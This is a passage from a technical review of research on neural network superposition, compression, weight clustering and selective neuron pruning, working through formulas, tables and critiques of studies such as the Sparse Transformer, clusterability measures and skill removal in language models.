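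The proof works by counting how many different settings the weights must allow. Suppose a network has to reorder 1,000 features, and its weights determine the new order. There are 1,000! possible orders, and each needs a different setting of the weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(1,000!) bits, or about 8,530. If they form a single square matrix with 8 bits per weight, the matrix needs at least 1,067 weights and therefore 33 neurons. More generally, computing m features takes at least on the order of m log m bits of weights and √(m log m) neurons. Adler and Shavit construct a network that comes close to this minimum, using on the order of √m × log m neurons.

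The result limits every form of compression, including pruning and distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a larger one. Below a certain number of bits, the weights cannot specify all the operations.

This minimum number of bits applies whether or not the features overlap. A neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so a network can check 1,000 pairs of features with 1,000 separate neurons and only 2,000 nonzero incoming weights, plus a record of where those weights are. Adler and Shavit's network mixes features together, which takes far fewer neurons as the number of pairs, m, grows. But its number of weights grows as m(log m)², faster than the 2m nonzero weights in the version with separate neurons.

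These results concern yes-or-no features, very few of which are active at once. The size of Adler and Shavit's construction grows exponentially with the number of active features, and their strictest limits assume that the outputs must come in a fixed order. How much a network can compute also depends on how it cleans up interference. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) contrasts their construction, which applies a threshold after each stage and handles nearly n² features, with an approximate method by Hänni and colleagues that handles on the order of n^1.5.

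### A language model with mostly separate neurons

There is no list of an ordinary language model's true features to check these theories against. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) therefore built a language model whose neurons are mostly separate from the start, then compressed part of it.

Korznikov and colleagues trained a five-layer transformer on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens (words or pieces of words), and a block of neurons called an MLP, which processes each token separately. In their Sparse Transformer, only the K most active neurons in each MLP keep their outputs, and the rest are set to zero. They trained 35 versions, one for each combination of seven MLP widths (from 256 to 16,384 neurons per layer) and five settings of K (8, 16,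 32, 64 or no limit). All 35 used the same random seed and the same training data in the same order.

The main model has 8,192 neurons per layer, and at most eight are active on any token. To test whether its neurons have clear meanings, the researchers sampled 100 of them and gave GPT-4o-mini the passages that activated each one most. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron, then used the description to predict whether the neuron was active in each of 20 new passages, half of which did activate it. The AutoInterp score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives 0.5.

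| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | AutoInterp score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowest dense model | 256 | None | 0.565 |
| Dense model that predicts text equally well | 1,024 | None | 0.605 |
| Dense model of equal width | 8,192 | None | 0.667 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Adding neurons alone made little difference. The dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer scored only slightly higher than the one with 1,024, and their confidence intervals overlap. Most of the improvement came from limiting the number of active neurons, so relieving a shortage may not separate features unless training also favors separation.

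The limit also had a cost. The dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer predicted text as well as the Sparse Transformer did with eight times as many. A formula fitted to all 35 models summarises the trade-off:

loss = 1.696 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015

where M is the MLP's width in multiples of 256 neurons. Cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times the width to keep the same loss. Very wide models also waste neurons. At a width of 16,384 with eight active, 22.9% of the neurons almost never fired, compared with 3.5% in the main model.

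Korznikov and colleagues also looked for circuits. Given the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model assigns "eat" a probability of 0.98. Eleven of its 40,960 neurons were enough to keep 95% of that probability when all the others were set to zero. Some responded to words in the prompt, some to hunger or to a named character, and some promoted verbs such as "eat". Setting only the 11 to zero cut the probability to a fifth. Of 16 prompts, 15 had a circuit of at most 50 neurons that kept 95% of the probability, and the median size was 12.

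The paper calls this 95% test "faithfulness", but the test compares only the probability of one word, so a circuit could pass without computing the answer the way the whole model does. The model could also reach some answers without the circuit. For a prompt that should end in "mirror", three neurons preserved 96% of the probability, yet removing them left 91% of it. The paper gives no circuits from the dense models for comparison, so it is unclear how much the limit on active neurons contributed to the circuits' small size.

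Even this model has superposition outside its MLP neurons. Each neuron adds its own vector to a 256-dimensional stream of information shared by all layers, so the 8,192 vectors in each layer cannot all be perpendicular. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether two methods could recover the known vectors in one layer. A sparse autoencoder, which learns only from the MLP's output, found vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.465 to the true ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to predict the MLP's output from its input, reached 0.709. Both fell well short of full recovery, even though the researchers gave them the correct number of neurons and the correct limit on activity.

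### Compressing 8,192 neurons into 1,024

For the compression test, Korznikov and colleagues took the MLP from one middle layer and trained a smaller, dense MLP with 1,024 neurons only to reproduce its outputs. They did not limit how many of the neurons could be active. The copy was close, with a normalised error of 0.078, where zero is a perfect match.

Each original neuron was traced to the new ones by recording the new neurons' average activity whenever it was active. About 20 of the 1,024 new neurons accounted for 80% of that activity. Each new neuron drew 80% of its own activity from about 150 original ones. One new neuron combined four unrelated functions of the original network: predicting body parts after "own", verbs after "they", words such as "again" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon".

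If each of the 8,192 original neurons maps to 20 new ones, there are 163,840 connections, or 160 for each of the 1,024 new neurons, so the figure of 150 follows almost automatically from the figure of 20. The more informative result is that each original neuron mapped to only about 20 new ones rather than hundreds. The new neurons' incoming and outgoing weights also resembled weighted averages of the weights of the neurons they had absorbed, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for shuffled data. Compression had blended the original functions in a fairly orderly way, which gives some hope of separating them again.

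Original neurons that were often active together also tended to map to the same new neurons. This seems to conflict with Elhage and colleagues' toy models, in which features that often occurred together had perpendicular directions, which kept them from interfering. But the method of measurement explains at least part of the overlap, because if two original neurons usually fire together, the average recorded for one includes activity from new neurons that are responding to the other.

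The experiment is the most direct demonstration so far that compressing a language model's neurons can mix them. But the new MLP was narrower and also had no limit on how many neurons could be active. Without a dense copy that kept all 8,192 neurons, it is hard to say how much of the mixing came from the loss of width. The low score of the wide dense model in the table suggests that the lack of a limit mattered too.

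The experiment also covered only one layer of a five-layer model. Korznikov and colleagues note that neurons in a model this small specialise in grammar, characters' states and simple story conventions, and that the model lacks abstract reasoning and broad knowledge of the world. Features involved in such reasoning or knowledge might mix differently.

### Few neurons or few weights

The theory and the Sparse Transformer results suggest that the effect of compression depends on what it reduces. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested this by adding neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same.

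The researchers' simplest task had 32 on-or-off inputs in eight groups of four. A network had to answer yes if all four inputs in at least one group were on. They first trained a dense network with eight neurons, then replaced each neuron with two copies and divided its incoming weights between them. Because the copies also needed outgoing weights, they deleted the smallest weights until the total matched the original. The dense and split networks then trained for the same additional time. The dense network reached 78.7% accuracy. The 16-neuron network reached 99.4% when the division kept each group of inputs together, and 88.7% when the division was random.

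Random division helps because it makes a neuron unlikely to respond to two complete groups. To do so, the neuron must receive all eight of their inputs, and the chance that all eight end up in the same copy is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 128. The weights for each group also appear in several neurons, so at least one copy is likely to keep a whole group together.

The gains were generally largest when there were few neurons relative to the number of groups, but they levelled off beyond about 16 groups. Kong and colleagues also widened image classifiers in this way, which made them more accurate. They worked with small models and left transformers for later research.

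A narrow dense network and a wide network with few nonzero weights can take up similar amounts of memory, not counting the record of where the nonzero weights are, even though features must share neurons much more in the narrow one. Structured pruning and distillation into a narrower model both produce narrow networks. Unstructured pruning can leave the width unchanged, so superposition gives less reason to expect it to mix features. But deleting weights from a trained network may not separate features that are already mixed. Kong and colleagues trained their network further after adding neurons, and weight-sparse transformers lose most of their nonzero weights during training rather than after it.

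Limiting the number of active neurons, as the Sparse Transformer does, doesn't necessarily save storage or computation. Each of its MLPs stores eight times as many weights as an MLP in the dense model that predicts text equally well. It must also compute the activations of all 8,192 neurons to find the eight most active. Even if it then skips the outgoing weights of every inactive neuron, it performs about four times as many multiplications as the smaller dense MLP.

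Elhage and colleagues argue that a network is really limited by its number of arithmetic operations rather than its number of neurons, and that the two rise together only because ordinary networks compute every neuron on every input. If a network could skip its inactive neurons, it could replace a polysemantic neuron with a separate neuron for each feature with little extra computation. Mixture-of-experts models are a partial step in that direction because they use only some blocks of neurons for each token, though they still have to store all the blocks.

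## Whether clusters in the weights do separate jobs

If each task had its own neurons, the strong connections should mostly link neurons that serve the same task. A researcher could then find the tasks by looking for clusters in the weights, without running the network, and an engineer could prune the connections between clusters. Many trained networks do have clusters, though faint ones, but the evidence that each cluster does a separate job is much weaker.

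### Measuring weight modularity

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues) treats a network as a graph. Each neuron is a node, and each weight is an edge whose strength is the weight's absolute value. In image networks, the nodes are filters, and the strength of an edge is the sum of the absolute values of the weights connecting two filters.

Take a layer with two input neurons, 1 and 2, and two output neurons, 3 and 4.

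| | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A neuron's degree is the total strength of its edges, which is 1 for all four neurons here. The volume of a cluster, vol(X), is the sum of its neurons' degrees. If a division splits the network into clusters X₁ to X_k, its normalised cut, or n-cut, is

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

where W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) is the total strength of the edges that leave cluster Xᵢ. Suppose neurons 1 and 3 form one cluster and neurons 2 and 4 the other. Each cluster has a volume of 2, and the edges between them have a total strength of 0.2, so the n-cut is 0.2/2 + 0.2/2 = 0.2. Pairing 1 with 4 and 2 with 3 gives 1.8, which is much worse. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the share of an average cluster's edge strength that leaves the cluster. For the better division, that is 10%.

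A real network has too many possible divisions to check them all, so Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering, an approximate method for finding a good one. Let A be the matrix of edge strengths and D the diagonal matrix of degrees. The algorithm finds the k eigenvectors of D⁻¹(D − A) with the smallest eigenvalues, uses their entries as coordinates for the neurons, and groups neurons that lie close together. For the small layer and k = 2, these eigenvectors are (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1). Neurons 1 and 3 get the coordinates (1, 1) and neurons 2 and 4 get (1, −1), so the algorithm finds the better division.

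A low n-cut can also arise by chance, especially if a few weights are large and the rest are close to zero. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffle the weights within each layer, usually 50 times, and compute the n-cut of every shuffled network. The small layer's two strong and two weak edges can be arranged in six ways. Two of these have an n-cut of 0.2. The other four attach both strong edges to the same neuron, and their lowest n-cut is about 1.05. A third of shuffles would match the original, so its low n-cut could easily be due to chance. A chance match is much less likely in a network with thousands of weights.

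The graph leaves out the weights' signs and, like magnitude pruning, ignores the activations that flow through each weight. The n-cut can also change without any change in the network's behaviour. If an engineer multiplies a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by ten and divides its outgoing weights by ten, the graph changes even though the network computes exactly the same outputs.

### Trained networks and their shuffles

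Filan and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, small convolutional networks, and a larger one called VGG. The data included MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). They divided each network into 12 clusters before and after pruning 90% of its weights. Each row below is an average over five networks.

| Network and data | Dropout | Pruned | N-cut | N-cut of shuffles | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles |
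|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | No | No | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | No | Yes | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Yes | No | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Yes | Yes | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | No | No | 10.69 | 10.67 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | Yes | Yes | 10.27 | 10.07 | 0 of 5 |
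| VGG, CIFAR-10 | No | Yes | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Yes | No | 8.84 | 8.28 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Yes | Yes | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

In the fully connected networks without dropout, pruning lowered the n-cut by 1.14, but it also lowered that of the shuffles by 0.98. Most of the improvement therefore came from having fewer weights, not from where the remaining ones were. Dropout had more effect on the gap between the trained networks and their shuffles, which after pruning was 0.90 with dropout and 0.30 without it. In the small convolutional networks, pruning never made the n-cut lower than that of the shuffles, and VGG networks needed dropout as well as pruning to achieve this. Penalties on large weights had erratic effects.

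The paper's first version was titled *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), a claim that later results on convolutional networks don't support in general. That version also tested fully connected networks by shuffling only the weights that survived pruning, which kept the pattern of connections the same. The resulting networks were more clusterable than fully shuffled ones but less clusterable than the trained originals, so both the choice of which weights to prune and the sizes of those that remained contributed to the clusters.

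Six unpruned image classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were each more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffles. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 4.125 against 4.185 for ResNet-50. Even in the pruned MNIST networks with dropout, about 70% of an average cluster's edge strength led out of the cluster, compared with 77% in the shuffles. Clusters that beat every shuffle are unlikely to be an accident, but they can still be far from separate.

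Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form because different parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they trained networks on pictures of two digits side by side, with the last digit of their sum as the label. A network could process each half separately and combine the results at the end. All five networks were more clustered than versions with shuffled weights, both before and after pruning. When the two digits were always the same and the label was that digit, this was true of only two of five networks before pruning and three of five after.

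Another experiment gave evidence against the idea that clusters do separate jobs. Its training data mixed MNIST digits with pictures of vertical lines for the network to count. If separate regions handled the two kinds of picture, the n-cut should have been lower than for a network trained on either kind alone. With pruning and no dropout, it was 7.96, between 7.36 for lines alone and 8.88 for digits alone.

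Clusters also appeared when the data had nothing meaningful to separate. Ten networks memorised 3,000 pictures of random noise with random labels. All ten were more clustered than copies with shuffled weights, by about as much as networks trained on real images. Networks trained on 60,000 such pictures, too many to memorise, did not show the same effect. Learning seems to produce clusters whether or not the data contain subtasks that a person could name.

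### What the clusters respond to

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether clusters have distinct functions by comparing them with random groups of neurons. They divided each network into 16 clusters, or 32 for ImageNet models, and split every cluster by layer. They matched each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They formed the clusters in four ways, using either weights or correlations between neurons' activations, and clustering either the whole network at once or one layer at a time.

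Ablating a cluster tests whether it is important. More clusters than chance would predict caused unusually large drops in accuracy when ablated. But in 13 of the 20 combinations of network and clustering method, ablating a cluster did less damage on average than ablating a random group.

If a cluster specialised in recognising trucks, ablating it should harm performance on trucks much more than on other classes. Hod and colleagues measured the gap in damage between the worst-hit class and the least-hit one. In all 20 combinations, the gap was smaller on average for clusters than for random groups, so ablating a cluster usually spread the damage more evenly across classes than ablating a random group did.

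The clusters did better on a test of visual features. For each cluster, the researchers generated an image to activate all its neurons as strongly as possible. A single image can do this well only if the neurons respond to related things. In the CIFAR-10 VGG networks, clusters based on activations scored about twice as high as random groups, though grouping neurons that are active together makes a high score likely. Clusters based only on weights provide a stronger test, and in the two ImageNet VGG models they scored roughly 10% to 20% higher than random groups.

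The neurons in a cluster therefore tend to share visual features rather than classes. This fits a network in which many classes use the same curve or texture detectors. A researcher might find such a group easier to label than a random one, but an engineer couldn't remove a single class by deleting it. Hod and colleagues recommend using their measures to choose groups for closer study, since the measures do not identify what a group does.

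Another difficulty is that neurons can be grouped by different criteria. In *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) grouped them either by what drives them or by what they affect downstream. Methods of the same kind usually produced similar clusters, but the clusters differed considerably between the two kinds. Someone who labels neurons by the inputs that excite them may therefore draw different boundaries from someone who wants to remove an output. Lange and colleagues also found that dropout increased modularity dramatically, while other ways of regularising the weights had modest effects.

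### Training for modular weights

Ordinary training produces only faint clusters, so some researchers have tried to strengthen them. Before training, Filan and colleagues gave each hidden neuron one of ten random tags, then strengthened the connections between neurons with the same tag and weakened the others. After ordinary training and pruning, fully connected MNIST networks had an n-cut of 5.75, compared with 9.20 for shuffled versions of the same networks, with no loss of accuracy. The method had much less effect on convolutional networks. Because the tags were random, the clusters are very unlikely to have matched separate tasks before training, though they might have taken some on during it.

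Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, added a term to the training loss that discourages connections between clusters. In the version from 2025, the term rewards a high value of

C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

C is 1 when clusters are completely separate and averages 0.25 for four equal clusters chosen at random. In the small layer from earlier, 10% of the absolute edge strength crosses between clusters, but C is still 1.62/1.64, or 0.99, because squaring makes weak edges count for very little.

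The 2024 paper used small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with one layer divided into four clusters. The networks reached a clusterability of 0.99 and were about as accurate as before. Golechha and colleagues then tested whether each cluster was sufficient to recognise a class by switching off the other three, and whether it was necessary by switching off that cluster alone. Some clusters came close to recognising particular classes by themselves. The researchers concluded that the clusters had specialised, but they showed these results only for the clustered networks.

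Golechha withdrew that paper in July 2025. The longer *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) made the missing comparison and reversed the conclusion. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, arbitrary groups of neurons specialised by class about as much as the trained clusters did.

The 2025 study also covered language models. With four clusters, two passes of finetuning raised Pythia-70M's clusterability from 0.24 to 0.97. Even at 0.97, about a quarter of the total absolute edge strength would still run between clusters if all the weights inside clusters had one magnitude and all those between clusters had another. In Gemma, a model with about a billion weights, the researchers looked for clusters that handled particular categories of chemistry question. They found hardly any specialisation with or without the clusterability term, and the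 clustered model performed worse.

The results for GPT-2, another language model, are harder to use because Golechha and colleagues interpret them in two incompatible ways. In the main text, they write that only one or two clusters of the modular model could handle most examples alone, which suggests specialisation. In an appendix, they take the same results to mean that any of three clusters could handle many of the examples, which suggests redundancy.

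The arrangement of a network's weights may reveal little about how it works. Golechha and colleagues made every component of a one-layer transformer completely clusterable, and it still solved the task it was trained on, modular addition (adding numbers and keeping the remainder). Its internal patterns closely resembled those that earlier researchers had found in ordinary transformers, which suggests that it used the same algorithm.

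The clustered network in the 2024 paper still had one advantage, which was its smaller circuits. Golechha and colleagues extracted a circuit for each CIFAR-10 class by repeatedly deleting connections that did not contribute. Circuits in the ordinary network had 61% more parameters on average than those in the clustered one. A smaller circuit gives a researcher less to examine, even if its cluster has no special function.

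The reason the circuits shrank is less clear. The 2025 paper argues that the clusterability term could not have shrunk them just by removing weights, because only 1,024 connections, or 0.37% of the network's 271,424 parameters, run between clusters. But the circuits contain about 1% of the parameters or less, so removing 0.37% could matter. The count of 1,024 also appears too low. A layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs, divided into four equal clusters, has 1,024 connections inside the clusters and 3,072 between them. Deleting those 3,072 would leave a circuit fewer connections to use in that layer, even if the network had not reorganised its computation. More modular weights also do not always come with simpler circuits, as pruned vision transformers show.

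Confining features to clusters also reduces how many a layer can store. Capacity grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so four groups of 16 can store far fewer features in total than one group of 64. Golechha and colleagues see this as an advantage when training a sparse autoencoder on the layer, because the autoencoder has fewer possible features to search through. They acknowledge that modularity also limits what the network can express. That could be a serious drawback for a language model with many rare features.

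*CRESPR* (2024), from the University of Massachusetts Boston, imposes modules by pruning. The method deletes weights so that the remaining connections lie mostly inside separate units, each of which carries a subgroup of the input features towards the classification. The paper uses the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the network's error curves as pairs of weights change together, to explain why this works. CRESPR performed better than the best existing methods at high and extremely high pruning ratios. This is evidence that modular weights can make a network easier to prune, at least when very few weights will remain. The paper gives only one worked example to support its claim that the pruned network is also easier to interpret.

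### How separate the weights must be

In most of these networks, nobody knows in advance which tasks should separate. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, designed the task and the network together so that the right division was obvious. Their network has two modules of 25 neurons, and each module receives a different handwritten digit. The network must recognise the digits, but the answer also depends on whether they are both odd, both even or one of each. In principle, each module can recognise its own digit and exchange a single bit with the other.

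Every neuron connects to all the others in its own module. Only a fraction p of the 625 possible connections from one module to the other exists. The standard measure of structural modularity for this design is

Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p)

Q equals the share of connections that stay inside a module, minus the half expected by chance. It is 0 when the modules are fully connected to each other and 0.5 when they are completely separate.

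Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. They trained a separate network to read each digit from a module's activations, ablated one module at a time, and checked how much a module's activations changed when one digit stayed fixed and the other varied. On all three measures, specialisation was weak even when Q was above 0.4, and rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. A Q of 0.4 allows about 69 of the 625 connections, while a Q of 0.49 allows only about six.

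At a Q of 0.4, 10% of the connections cross between modules, the same share as in the four-neuron layer, which looked neatly divided. The trained MNIST networks are much less separated, with about 70% of an average cluster's edge strength leaving the cluster. The comparison is loose because those networks had 12 clusters instead of two, but it helps explain why they could be more clustered than every shuffled version and still show little specialisation. In the 2021 version of their paper, Béna and Goodman conclude that imposing moderate structural modularity is unlikely to produce functional modularity on its own. They recommend either extremely sparse connections between modules or some other method of inducing specialisation.

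Specialisation depended on the inputs and the size of the modules as well as the number of connections. Modules specialised less when the two digits were often the same, because knowing one digit made the other easier to predict. When both modules received both digits, module size mattered most, and specialisation appeared once a single module was too small to recognise both digits.

This last result qualifies the argument that a shortage of neurons mixes features together. A shortage can also make modules specialize, if each module is too small for two tasks but the whole network has room for both. However, these are very small networks with two known tasks, and pruning a large model does not ordinarily leave modules of the right size.

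If no connection led from one group of neurons to another, directly or through other neurons, ablating the first group could not change the second group's activations. An engineer could then delete the first group without affecting any task whose outputs depended only on the second. But one group might still perform several tasks, or both might perform the same one, and the weights alone can't rule out either case. A network can also have separable tasks but no visible clusters, as in the four-block layer after rotation.

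### Modules that compete for inputs

Another approach is to leave the weights unconstrained and train groups of neurons to respond to different inputs. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) divides a layer of 512 neurons into four modules. For each picture, only the most active module keeps its output, and the outputs of the other three are set to zero. An extra loss term, which does not use the class labels, encourages a clear winner for each picture and even use of the modules overall.

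They compared this method with ordinary training and with the clusterability loss, using 100 classes from ImageNet. One test measured how much the identity of the most active module reveals about a picture's class, on a scale from 0 to about 1.39. The score was 0.036 for the ordinary network, 0.049 with clustered weights and 0.649 with competing modules. All three classified between 57% and 59% of pictures correctly. However, the test favours competing modules, because that method directly trains the network to have one clearly dominant module per picture.

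Ablation gave a more mixed result. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the module that was most often dominant for it, then removed one module at a time. These are the average losses in accuracy for one of the layers they tested:

| Training method | Loss on the module's own classes | Loss on other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.2 points | 21.6 points |
| Clustered weights | 37.4 points | 15.5 points |
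| Competing modules | 22.4 points | 11.4 points |

By this measure, clustering the weights increased specialisation. The gap between a module's own classes and the others was 21.9 points, about twice the gap in the ordinary network and larger than the gap with competing modules. In a later layer, however, the competing modules had the largest gap. In the clustered network, a few modules were dominant for most of the classes, whereas the competing modules shared the classes almost equally.

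None of the three methods made the classes separable. In both layers, deleting a module to remove its classes would have lowered accuracy on the remaining classes by at least 9 percentage points on average. The networks were right less than 60% of the time even before any deletion.

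## What removing one task's neurons does to other tasks

Researchers can test separability more directly, without considering how neurons are connected, by removing the neurons that one task needs and measuring the damage to other tasks. If the tasks were separable, only performance on the first task would drop. In trained networks, performance usually drops far more on that task than on unrelated ones, but it also drops on related tasks, and the damage spreads as more neurons are removed.

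### Scoring neurons by their activity

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, remove skills with a method they call selective pruning. It needs two sets of examples. The forget set represents the skill to remove, such as program code, and the retain set represents what the model should keep, such as general text. The method works as follows:

1. Run the model on both sets and record each neuron's average absolute activation on each.
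2. Give each neuron a score, which is high if it is much more active on the forget set than on the retain set.
3. Delete the 2% of neurons with the highest scores by setting their incoming and outgoing weights to zero.
4. Repeat with the pruned model, because backup neurons may have taken over from the deleted ones.

The score of neuron n is

Score(n) = I(forget, n) / (I(retain, n) + ε)

where I is the average absolute activation and ε is a small constant. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the model has these three neurons:

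| Neuron | Average on code | Average on general text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 5.45 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.24 |
| C | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.20 |

Neuron A is removed first. Neuron B is more active on code, but it is almost as active on general text. Neuron C is nearly inactive on everything, but without ε it would have a score of 20 and be removed before A.

Pochinkov and Schoots pruned neurons in the MLP blocks of several language models until none were left, testing each model along the way. In OPT, a model with 6.7 billion weights, accuracy at predicting code had fallen by about 35% when accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%. By the time code accuracy was down by 80%, general text accuracy was down by 20%. Some neurons clearly matter much more to code than to other text, but removing most of the model's ability to predict code also made it worse at predicting general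 text.

How much removing one task's neurons harmed another task depended on the pair of tasks. Python was harder to separate from other code than code was from general text. In an image classifier, recognising birds was easy to separate from recognising everything else.

How well skills could be separated also depended on the model. For four models of up to 1.4 billion weights, Pochinkov and Schoots recorded the largest gap they could create between the loss on code and the loss on general text. Pruning MLP neurons gave a gap of 46 percentage points in Pythia, the only model trained without dropout, and 52 to 60 points in the other three. The researchers had expected dropout to make skills harder to separate by adding redundancy, and suggest that it may instead make neurons more specialised. That would fit the evidence that dropout makes weights more clustered, but the models also differ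 in training data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of dropout.

Pochinkov and Schoots did not test how much finetuning it would take to restore a removed skill. If a little would be enough, the model probably still has much of what it needs for that skill.

### Side effects in an image model and a language model

*Modularity in Transformers* (Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman, 2024) applied selective pruning to many categories at once to see which ones depend on the same neurons. Its printed score formula appears to be inverted. The formula divides a neuron's activity on the reference data by its activity on the data to unlearn, and the method then selects the neurons with the highest scores. Neuron A in the table would score only 0.16, while a neuron that responded to general text and never to code would rank near the top. Deleting such neurons would harm general text and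 spare code, the opposite of what the paper reports. The paper also describes its method as analogous to the earlier one, so the error is probably only in the printed formula.

The image model was a vision transformer (ViT) trained to recognise the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, which fall into 20 broader categories such as fish and insects. For each category, Pochinkov and colleagues deleted MLP neurons until accuracy on that category had fallen by a target of 50% or 80%. For the language model, Mistral 7B, they used kinds of text as the categories, such as medical abstracts and court opinions, and aimed for a 20% drop in next-token accuracy. The neurons selected for a category made up, on average, 12.5% of the MLP neurons in the ViT and 3.4% in Mistral.

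In the ViT, performance on similar categories tended to drop together. Fish, aquatic mammals and reptiles formed one such group, and insects and other invertebrates formed another. At the 80% target, pruning became much less selective. The researchers suspect that the attention layers, which they did not prune, still carried too much information about the category.

They tested Mistral on all the other kinds of text and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. These are some of the results, with accuracy as a share of the unpruned model's:

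| Neurons removed for | Tested on | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed abstracts | PubMed abstracts | 80% |
| PubMed abstracts | Professional medicine questions | 62% |
| PubMed abstracts | Medical genetics questions | 65% |
| PubMed abstracts | European history questions | 97% |
| Code | Stack Exchange posts | 86% |
| Stack Exchange posts | Code | 76% |
| European Parliament proceedings | Philosophy papers | 98% |
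| Philosophy papers | European Parliament proceedings | 44% |

Removing the neurons for PubMed, a database of medical research, lowered scores on medical exam questions but barely changed scores on history questions, roughly as one would expect if those neurons held medical knowledge. The medical exam scores also fell proportionally more than accuracy on PubMed abstracts, which shows that the side effects of pruning can exceed the intended effect.

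Some scores rose, and removing Mistral's code neurons brought its abstract algebra score to 118% of the original. That gain would be only five questions, because the percentages for this subject fit a baseline of 28 correct answers out of 100, close to guessing among four options.

Many of the effects were lopsided. Removing the neurons for philosophy papers more than halved accuracy on parliamentary proceedings, a far larger drop than removing the proceedings' own neurons caused. Removing the proceedings' neurons had almost no effect on accuracy on philosophy papers. One likely reason is that the researchers fixed the size of the accuracy drop for each category, not the number of neurons removed. A category that is hard to damage requires more deletions, which are more likely to affect other categories.

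A neuron's depth may also affect how much changing it harms other tasks. In the 2026 paper *Selective Neuron Amplification in Transformer Language Models*, multiplying the activations of 15 arithmetic neurons in layer 8 by 2.5 made a model's poetry 8 to 12 percentage points less fluent, while changing the poetry neurons in layer 21 had no meaningful effect on arithmetic. The change in layer 8 passes through every later layer, including the ones that matter for poetry, whereas the model has already done the arithmetic by layer 21. Deleting early neurons should harm other tasks for the same reason.

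### Overlap before and after training

Pochinkov and colleagues also compared the lists of selected neurons directly. If N_i is the set of neurons selected for category i, the overlap of category i with category j is

|N_i ∩ N_j| / |N_i|

The overlap of task i with task j is the share of i's neurons that j's list also contains. It can differ by direction. If i has 100 neurons, j has 400 and they share 50, the overlap is 50% of i's neurons but 12.5% of j's. Some overlap is expected by chance, since two random selections of 12.5% of the neurons share 12.5% of their members on average.

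The researchers repeated the selection in untrained copies of both models, with random weights, and the overlaps followed a pattern similar to that in the trained models. Similar inputs produce similar activations even in an untrained network, so the same neurons can score highly for two similar data sets. Part of the overlap in trained models may therefore come from the resemblance between the data sets rather than from how the models are organised.

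Training did change the pattern. The most extreme overlaps shrank, roughly in proportion to how dissimilar the categories were. Some similar categories that had shared few neurons, such as the two groups of vehicles in CIFAR-100, shared more after training. In Mistral, overlaps generally fell. Pochinkov and colleagues take the resemblance to the random models as some evidence for a weak form of the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a network contains promising subnetworks before training begins. Similarity between the inputs seems a simpler explanation. The study used only one random copy of each model, so it is also hard to know how much the pattern varies between copies.

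### Learning which weights a task needs

A neuron's activity is only a rough guide to its importance, because later layers may not use it. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) instead search for the smallest part of a network that can still do a task. They work with individual weights, since two tasks can use the same neuron through different connections.

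The method freezes the trained weights and learns a mask that keeps or deletes each one. Weight i gets a number lᵢ, and the probability of keeping the weight is

σ(lᵢ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−lᵢ))

Each lᵢ starts at about 2.2, which gives a probability of 0.9. At every training step, the method randomly keeps or deletes each weight according to its probability and runs what remains on the chosen task. Gradient descent then adjusts the lᵢ to reduce

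error on the task + α Σ lᵢ

The right-hand term lowers every probability. The error counteracts this for weights that are important to the task, and α sets the balance between the two. Because the choice between keeping and deleting a weight is not differentiable, the method uses a smooth approximation to compute gradients. The final mask keeps every weight whose probability is above 0.5.

Csordás and colleagues don't let the mask rescale weights, because rescaling could change what the network computes. But choosing which weights to delete is still a form of training, so the resulting subnetwork may solve the task differently from the full network.

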